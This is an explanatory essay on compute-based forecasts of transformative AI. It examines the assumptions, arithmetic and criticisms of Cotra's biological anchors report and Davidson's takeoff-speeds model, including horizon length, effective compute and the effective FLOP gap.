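# Is more compute enough? The evidence behind compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

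## What does it mean to say that scaling compute is enough?

Compute-based forecasting predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic it would take to produce such a system, and then when somebody will be able to pay for it. The approach owes most of its influence to two reports from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds efforts to reduce risks from AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate the arithmetic needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Tom Davidson (2023) extended Cotra's framework in his *Takeoff speeds report* to ask how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of the world's mental work to doing all of it.

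Both forecasts depend on a claim that people often shorten to "scaling is enough". The phrase can mean several things, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. Telling them apart requires a few technical terms.

### Training, loss and power laws

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, a program feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well enough to write essays and computer code.

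*Loss* is the model's average prediction error. For language models, it is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39. Raising that probability to one in three lowers the loss to 1.10. Loss never reaches zero on real text, because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will write next.

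A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and it grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's work. Davidson estimates that a data-centre chip of that period performed around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one chip would have needed roughly 800 years to train PaLM. *Inference compute* is the compute used to run a model after training. It used to get little attention in discussions of scaling, but developers now use more of it by letting models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large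 gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to compute, data or size, and it usually takes the form of a *power law*:

error = k × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is compute, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. What marks out a power law is that equal multiples of compute bring equal percentage cuts in error. Take an invented case in which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 10% (b is then about 0.046):

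| Compute, relative to the start | Error, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 |

The error on this curve keeps falling as compute grows, but more and more slowly. Halving it takes nearly four million times the original compute. Many fitted laws also add a constant that the error approaches but never falls below.

### Effective compute

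Counting FLOP alone would miss the fact that methods improve. A training run today gets more out of each FLOP than a run in 2020 did, and Davidson handles this by multiplying the two quantities together:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Davidson measures effective compute in "2020-FLOP", so if algorithms become ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, one FLOP counts as ten. Physical compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so effective compute can grow through spending, hardware or algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase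 per year. They stress that each factor is uncertain, and they cite a newer estimate of sixfold for algorithms alone.

To say that a new algorithm is worth three times the compute, which is how effective compute measures progress, researchers must be able to estimate how much compute the old algorithm would have needed to match it. They can do this for a fixed target. One standard comparison uses the number of FLOP needed to equal the score that a network called AlexNet reached on an image-recognition test in 2012. But if a new method gives a model an ability that the old method would not have produced at any scale, effective compute can't assign a value to the advance.

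### What the forecasts are forecasting

In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told Daniel Filan that she defines "transformative" as making the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. This definition specifies an effect and leaves open whether one program or many would cause it. Cotra needs something more concrete for her calculations, so she pictures a single trained model, copied many times, that could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thinks that would be enough for a transformation and perhaps slightly more than necessary. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, picks a narrower target, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

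Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He treats AGI as somewhat harder to develop than transformative AI, so he raises Cotra's median compute requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

Whether any of this includes physical work depends on the definition. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak, choice of repair and moment-to-moment decisions therefore count, but the manual labour does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, lists a broader definition from expert surveys, which requires machines to match an ordinary worker in most occupations. On its face,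 that includes nursing and electrical work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether physical work counts.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI doesn't mention bodies or robots, but a tenfold rise in economic growth could be hard to get without them. In the growth model that Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if the amount of physical equipment and the level of technology stay fixed.

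### Three readings of "compute alone"

The claim that compute alone will lead to transformative AI may mean that existing methods, unchanged, would produce it on a large enough machine. This is the *frozen-methods* reading. The *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a set of projections that starts from 2020 budgets, assumes no significant improvement in methods for 20 to 50 years, apart from the work of making models bigger. This assumption is useful as a baseline but implausible as a prediction, and the same text acknowledges that real advances could greatly reduce the compute or data required.

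Under the *steady-progress* reading, compute grows and algorithms keep improving as they have been, so the same result takes less and less compute. Cotra and Davidson both hold this view. They estimate how much compute would have been needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, then lower that amount each year as algorithms improve. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson writes that software progress "merely decreases the compute required to train AGI", and that in his framework AGI comes from improving and enlarging current approaches, without discovering a new paradigm.

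That subtraction needs a starting number, so Cotra and Davidson have to make a *sufficiency assumption*, that some finite amount of compute would have been enough to train transformative AI (or, for Davidson, AGI) with the methods of 2020. Davidson lists this among the framework's limitations, but explains in a note that the assumption is less rigid than it sounds. He imagines giving the experts of 2020 the enormous new quantity of compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. They would presumably learn a good deal in that time, and how much they could learn before their methods stopped being "2020 methods" is a matter of judgement. Allowing for more learning makes the assumption easier to believe but harder to test.

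That allowance comes close to the *research-input* reading, on which compute matters because it helps people find better methods. Researchers with more compute can try more ideas, and can test them at a scale large enough to show whether they work. Epoch AI offers some historical support for this, pointing out that many of the techniques that succeeded in the deep-learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them properly. On this reading, more compute could lead to transformative AI through new discoveries, even if the methods of 2020 would fail at any scale. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that general intelligence needs. If so, running more of them would not remove the dependence on human conceptual breakthroughs.

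Davidson's model includes AI systems that speed up AI research, but he counts every resulting advance as an increase in effective compute, so the model isn't an example of the research-input reading. It still depends on there being some finite amount of compute that would have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

### The five links

The steady-progress claim is really a chain of five claims:

1. *Continuation*: scaling laws go on holding at sizes that nobody has yet tried.
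2. *Conversion*: lower error turns into useful ability.
3. *Coverage*: this happens in every field that matters for the outcome, including those with little data.
4. *Sufficiency*: a finite amount of compute takes the process all the way to transformative AI.
5. *Attainability*: somebody can afford that amount.

Most of the precise measurements concern continuation, and they don't make the other claims equally precise. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are commas, common words and the ends of familiar phrases. A model can lower its loss by getting better at those while making no progress on the rare tokens that decide whether a proof is valid. A small gain in accuracy can also make a model much more useful. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of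 the time finishes 90%. Genewein and colleagues treat the growth of compute as easier to forecast than its translation into capabilities.

Good evidence of conversion in one field doesn't establish coverage either. Text and code exist in huge quantities, and a computer can easily check much of the output. Neither is true of managing a hospital ward, for example. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems excelled at writing code and answering expert-level science questions, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to reason about physical space. Later models may well have closed those gaps, but the unevenness still matters to forecasters because trends from the fields where AI is strongest are a poor guide to its progress in weaker ones.

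More compute may not be enough even if the scaling curves hold exactly. Suppose that the error in some domain follows 0.6 + 0.4 × C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute and b is positive, and that an ability appears only when the error drops to 0.5. Every new training run would confirm the law, but the error would never fall below 0.6, so no finite amount of compute would produce the ability. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction in their RAND report when they separate whether the current trajectory continues from whether it leads to the right destination. The usual argument for sufficiency is that the human brain exists, so some finite process produced general intelligence. That is a fair argument that general intelligence is physically possible, but it leaves open whether the training methods of 2020 are the right kind of process.

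Sufficiency is easier to believe if we allow for far more compute, but that much compute is also harder to attain. Cotra's largest biological comparison is with all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A search on that scale produced human intelligence, but it is about 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond PaLM. At Genewein and colleagues' tenfold growth per year, effective compute would grow that much in about 17 years. However, part of their growth rate comes from investment rising 2.5-fold annually, which would multiply spending almost six million times over that period. A person can therefore accept sufficiency and still not expect compute to produce transformative AI for a very long time.

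A false assumption would undermine a compute-based forecast without showing that transformative AI is far away. Cotra told Filan that several specialised models, together with some conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. She also thought transformative AI could arrive later than forecast if developers could afford the compute and knew how to use it, but lacked the data or the training environments.

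## How does the biological anchors forecast turn compute into a date?

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time estimating how much compute a transformative model would have needed using 2020 methods, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Her compute estimate is a probability distribution that covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, so each median below is the middle of a very wide range.

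### The formula

For four of her six estimates, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds needed to get one useful unit of feedback. The last term is the number of units of feedback that a model with P parameters needs.

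Cotra derives her central value for F, 10¹⁶, from the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. As Scott Alexander (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Biological Anchors*, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing performs roughly one FLOP. Cotra takes 10¹⁵ as the brain's figure and multiplies it by ten, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She chose the factor of ten by judgement, based on a brief comparison of technologies with living things and rough impressions of how AI systems compare with animals.

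Cotra estimates P from F using the neural networks of the time, which typically performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. She expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, roughly the pace at which people speak, read and react. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

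K and α come from early scaling laws. Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data. Later research on language models put α closer to 1. If that value applied to models of GPT-3's size and larger (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 10¹¹ parameters), Cotra's requirement would rise about fivefold, which is small compared with her uncertainty about H.

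With these values, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, units of feedback, a little over two per parameter. The total then depends on H:

- If H is one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
- If H is one year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

These results are close to Cotra's medians for short and long horizons, 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon figures are less close than they appear, because her short-horizon category has a median horizon of 32 seconds, for which the central values give 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI's summary puts that category at about 10³² FLOP.

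### Why horizon length matters so much

Cotra defines horizon length as the amount of experience it would take, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This would be almost immediate if the task is predicting the next word, but might take years if the task is running a company.

Horizon length can be much shorter than the task itself. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained a program to play it to a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes. The program was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre overall strategy.

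Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. She doubts that a model could transform the economy by itself unless it could learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doesn't expect researchers to write an algorithm that does this directly, so she thinks they would have to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, so Cotra takes the length of a generation as a naive estimate of the horizon.

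She also lists several ways around the problem. People can reward a model immediately for steps they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without further training, and some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from very few examples.

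No one knows how these effects average out. If 1% of training data consisted of year-long episodes, the average horizon would be at least three and a half days. Cotra also tries a version in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. With *q* at 0.2 the average horizon is 4.4 years, and with *q* at 0.8 it is 15 minutes. She had no measurements to show which was closer to the truth. She calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and covers it with three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

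### Six anchors and one remainder

Cotra derives three "neural network" anchors from the three bands, adds three that start from other biological quantities, and gives each of the six a probability. The last two columns of the table show how she expects better algorithms to reduce the requirement after 2020.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
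|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain-level compute, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
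| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | not estimated | 10% | – | – |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. GPT-3's training data, for example, contained about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.

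The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than the far larger space of possible brains. A human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model would have very few parameters and so need little data. Cotra is sceptical because she calculates that, if this approach worked, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

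For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra then adjusts for the fact that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If a transformative model had needed only that much compute, or slightly more, some company would probably have trained one. She therefore rules out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and assigns less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which moves the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

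The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gives a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be, then divides up the rest. She can see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to one third.

### From a requirement to a year

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, a training run at the medium-horizon median would have cost $300 quadrillion, several thousand times the world's annual output. Three trends close the gap in Cotra's model.

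Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because it is easier to improve at a well-understood task than at one nobody has done yet. She also used her judgement to set limits on how much algorithms could improve in total.

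Cotra assumes the price of compute will halve every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of about a million. Alexander reports that prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, but that Cotra had heard good things about forthcoming chips and expected the faster long-run trend to return.

Cotra expects the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, about a thousand times as much as AlphaStar's. She then expects spending to double every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she bases on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

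Applied to the median estimate for the medium horizon, these trends give a date of about 2044. By then, algorithmic progress has cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If American output starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, the spending limit in 2044 is about $430 billion. A dollar buys nearly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the largest affordable run is slightly over 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, just enough to meet the requirement. The same calculation with the other medians gives about 2036 for the short horizon and 2063 for the long one. Because all three trends are exponential, a ten-millionfold difference in required compute changes the date by 27 years.

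Cotra runs this comparison over her whole distribution. According to Epoch AI, the result is a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounds the median to 2050. Actual spending and algorithmic progress have since outpaced her assumptions.

The curve rises slowly late in the century because algorithmic gains stop after about 45 years and price cuts after about 50, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out. After that, only economic growth makes larger training runs affordable. On the evolution anchor alone, the probability does not reach 50% until around 2090.

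### Where sufficiency enters

Cotra expresses the sufficiency assumption as a 90% probability that at least one of the six anchors would have provided enough compute to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, provided that developers also had the necessary data and training environments. For the other 10%, she assumes no transformative AI this century.

Cotra gives three main reasons for such a high figure. First, neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less compute than evolution used. AlphaStar's training run, for instance, was equivalent to less than a second of evolution. Second, natural selection was wasteful, since animal populations were much larger than the search for intelligence required and survival was a noisy signal of ability. Third, 10⁴¹ FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020,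 and Cotra thinks even experts have little basis for saying confidently what such a large run could not do. She puts the chance of failure at 10% and would accept 25%, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50%.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to think engineers can beat natural selection at particular skills. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar learned one game, while evolution had to produce the whole animal. The point about experts supports uncertainty more than it supports 90%, because if nobody can rule out what a run of that size could do, it is also hard to predict its abilities with much confidence.

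Cotra acknowledges that the optimisation methods of 2020 might fail to find a transformative model, however large the run. The obvious evidence for this concern was that models had so far shown little ability to learn complex new skills quickly. She replies that they were too small. By her formula, training an ordinary network to master unfamiliar video games would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. This is a fair defence, but it makes the assumption hard to test, because a missing ability can always be attributed to a lack of compute until somebody pays for the larger run.

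### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

The best-known attack on the method came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. Those supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI had still not been developed by 2010.

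Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's mistake was to use the brain at all. He argues that the compute needed to build AGI depends on how much people know about building it. Evolution produced the brain by methods unlike ours, so he thinks we can't use it to predict how that knowledge will grow or how much compute each level of it requires. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks AI and brains use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he expects the same to be true of computation.

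Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that computation is a better measure than power for reasons we can check. In a passage quoted by Alexander, he says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with power use, reached insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and begun to see and to recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thinks something like this is true of computation. His reply answers the objection that the unit is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that AI needs about as much computation as the brain.

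Yudkowsky's other main argument concerns new methods. Cotra models algorithmic progress as a gradual fall in the compute that today's approach needs, whereas he expects AGI, at least if it arrives as late as 2040, to come from an "algorithmically different approach". He argues that if her rates of progress held in the past, a program using 2006 methods should be able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a conclusion he finds absurd. He also expects estimates based on current methods to tend to be too high, because the compute needed by the most efficient known method falls as knowledge accumulates.

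*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) says most of this criticism targets assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. Karnofsky agrees that dramatically new approaches are possible, but notes that deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade and sees no reason to be confident that something else will have replaced it by 2040.

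Other replies that Alexander collects address the historical test. Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm keeps improving over a certain range of compute and that newer algorithms mostly extend this range, so a modest amount of extra compute can make up for using an older algorithm within its range, but no reasonable amount can beyond it. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, found this pattern in chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have saved it a factor of well over a thousand. Software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could not use so much extra compute.

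The chess results fit the research-input reading, but they give less support to Cotra's starting number. If old methods stop improving at some scale, there may be no amount of compute that is enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, even if compute was the main cause of progress.

### Moore's law and the case for bounds

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast restates Moore's law, the observation that computing power grows exponentially. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the amount people can afford will pass almost any target, whether or not that target is related to the brain.

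On Cotra's inputs, the medium-horizon median is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training compute. By 2044, when the two lines cross, higher spending accounts for about 5.6 of these, better algorithms for 3 and cheaper hardware for a little less than 3. Hardware contributes the least, but the forecast fails without it. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the medium-horizon run would still cost about $75 trillion after all the assumed algorithmic progress, far more than one per cent of American output in 2100, which would be about $2 trillion.

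The choice of anchors seems to matter less. Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of output, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is a weak test because his changes partly cancelled out, but the result fits nostalgebraist's complaint.

Getting a date from Moore's law requires an estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs. Under Cotra's assumptions, a training run could use no more than about 10³⁶ FLOP even in 2100, so if transformative AI needed 10⁵⁰, exponential growth in compute would not be enough to produce it this century. The biological anchors are an argument that the requirement is probably not that large.

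Karnofsky takes a similar view in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that the method has most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out, but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI is likely. On this reading, it matters little whether the median is 2045 or 2060, as long as the anchors that require the least compute are too low and those that require the most are high enough.

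The evolution anchor is an upper bound only if a search using 2020 methods would succeed with that much compute. It also counts only the computation inside nervous systems, leaving out the computation needed to simulate an environment for the animals. The lower bound is open to Yudkowsky's objection, since a new method could need much less compute than anything Cotra considered. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the opposite error in the near term. She thought the model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in that period, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and understates it in the long term, because researchers will probably have found approaches that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

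## How does the takeoff-speeds model use the same assumption?

Cotra forecasts the year when somebody can afford to train transformative AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, looks at the years just before that. He defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching to AI and could make the change within a year.

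The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5%, while at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

This question requires a stronger sufficiency assumption than Cotra's does. She needs a single sufficient amount of compute, but Davidson needs one for every share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, up to all of them. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP to do all cognitive tasks and 10³² FLOP to do 20% of them. The ratio between the two, here 10,000, is the *effective FLOP gap*. Even if 10³⁶ is correct, the model could be badly wrong about takeoff if progress from 20% to 100% depends on something other than effective compute.

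### Distance divided by speed

The basic calculation divides a distance by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ growth rate of effective compute

The model measures both the effective-compute gap and the speed of crossing it in orders of magnitude. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending, so the speed is the sum of their growth rates.

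Davidson expects all three to grow faster once investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumes happens when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, he assumes the world's spending on AI compute doubles every three years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, then faster as larger research budgets take effect. Software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Together, these rates come to about a third of an order of magnitude a year at first and more later, and he uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year as a round figure.

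Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Davidson guesses that this share would triple each year until it reached a limit, and that by 2030 it would have room to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold.

If the gap is four orders of magnitude, using a larger share of chips might cover one. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the other three take 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years. The first adds no time because developers can raise the share of chips while the other factors are growing. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same method gives 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 years, so halving the gap cuts the time by two thirds. These growth rates now look low. Effective compute for training has recently risen about tenfold a year, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought study by Davidson and Tom Houlden.

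### What partial automation adds

The eight-year figure leaves out any help from AI in developing better AI. To include it, Davidson uses a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour. If AI also increases output on its own tasks by that factor, total output rises by the same factor.

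Output could rise further if there were far more AI workers than there had been people, but the tasks that still need people would hold it back. A parameter called ρ (rho) describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another:

output = [average over tasks of (labour^ρ)]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a task with unlimited labour adds nothing to the average, so the average depends only on the human tasks. They make up a share 1 − x of the total, and each has 1/(1 − x) times its original labour. Substituting these values gives a maximum boost of 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, though he calls the evidence for this guess only weakly relevant.

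| Share of tasks automated (x) | Smallest boost, 1/(1 − x) | Largest boost, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The takeoff-speeds model applies the same formula to research, so automating half the tasks in chip design would at least double the work that goes into it each year. That wouldn't permanently double the rate of progress, because improvements get harder to find.

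As a rough estimate, suppose the tasks between 20% and 100% are spread evenly along the gap and AI progress speeds up by the smallest boost, 1/(1 − x). Crossing the gap then takes 40% of the time it would take without automation, which is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's simulations also give a factor of about 2.5, although they include larger boosts, diminishing returns and several bottlenecks. For example, in his full model, machines perform a fixed share of the tasks, and software researchers need compute for their experiments.

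With his best-guess inputs, takeoff in the full model lasts about 12 years without automation and five with it. When he ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the median fell to about three years. This is partly because some simulations assume AGI needs relatively little compute, so the gap can't be wide. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI may already be doing much of that research when takeoff begins.

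| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

All these figures assume full automation arrives by 2100. The median date is 2043, about ten years earlier than in Cotra's model for the same range of compute requirements, mostly because of the help from early AI systems.

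The results depend more on the compute requirement for AGI than on any other input. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date moved to 2033. The uncertainty in Cotra's biological anchors therefore affects Davidson's estimates of both how fast AI will advance and when it will arrive.

Davidson also lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the finished model (inference compute). OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including them brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. This loosens the assumption somewhat, because how much training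 compute is enough now depends on how much inference compute is available.

### How wide is the gap?

Nobody has measured the effective FLOP gap, and nobody could have in 2023, when Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He therefore estimates it from several indirect arguments.

The first sets an upper limit, because the gap can't be wider than the distance between existing AI and AGI. The largest training runs he considered used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude less than 10³⁶ (his published summary gives 7.5, apparently a slip). He also judged that AI from a run 300 times larger still couldn't do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude. The logic is sound, but the limit is only as reliable as the 10³⁶ estimate.

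Experience with language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. GPT-3's training run was some 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and anyone could try both models and get a feel for the difference. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which is a 90,000-fold increase (300 × 300), or almost five orders of magnitude. This is at least evidence about the right kind of system, but the guess of two is an impression from comparing models that were both far below the range in question.

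Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, provide evidence that is closer to a measurement. Davidson's extrapolation of GPT-style models' scores suggested that some tests would likely be solved with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. He expects the gap for jobs to be wider, because jobs vary more than language tests do. The argument would be stronger if the extrapolated scores had been observed, and if doing well on a test reliably meant being able to do a job.

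Comparisons between human brains suggest a much smaller gap. In the data Davidson uses, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude, or one if he counts only the computation in a lifetime of learning. He admits that this extrapolates "heroically". The correlation comes from people whose brains differ far less than tenfold, and brain size may not cause the difference in scores. The argument also puts intelligence on a single scale, although AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Scott Alexander notes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people can't, so it is hard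 to place on a human scale.

Another argument for a small gap is that automating half a job is difficult. A company may have to reorganise its work before it can hand over some of an employee's tasks, whereas a system that can do the whole job could replace the employee. If so, AI might not readily automate 20% of tasks until it can do nearly all of them. This is plausible, but it supports a smaller gap without giving an estimate of its size, and it makes the gap depend partly on how companies are organised.

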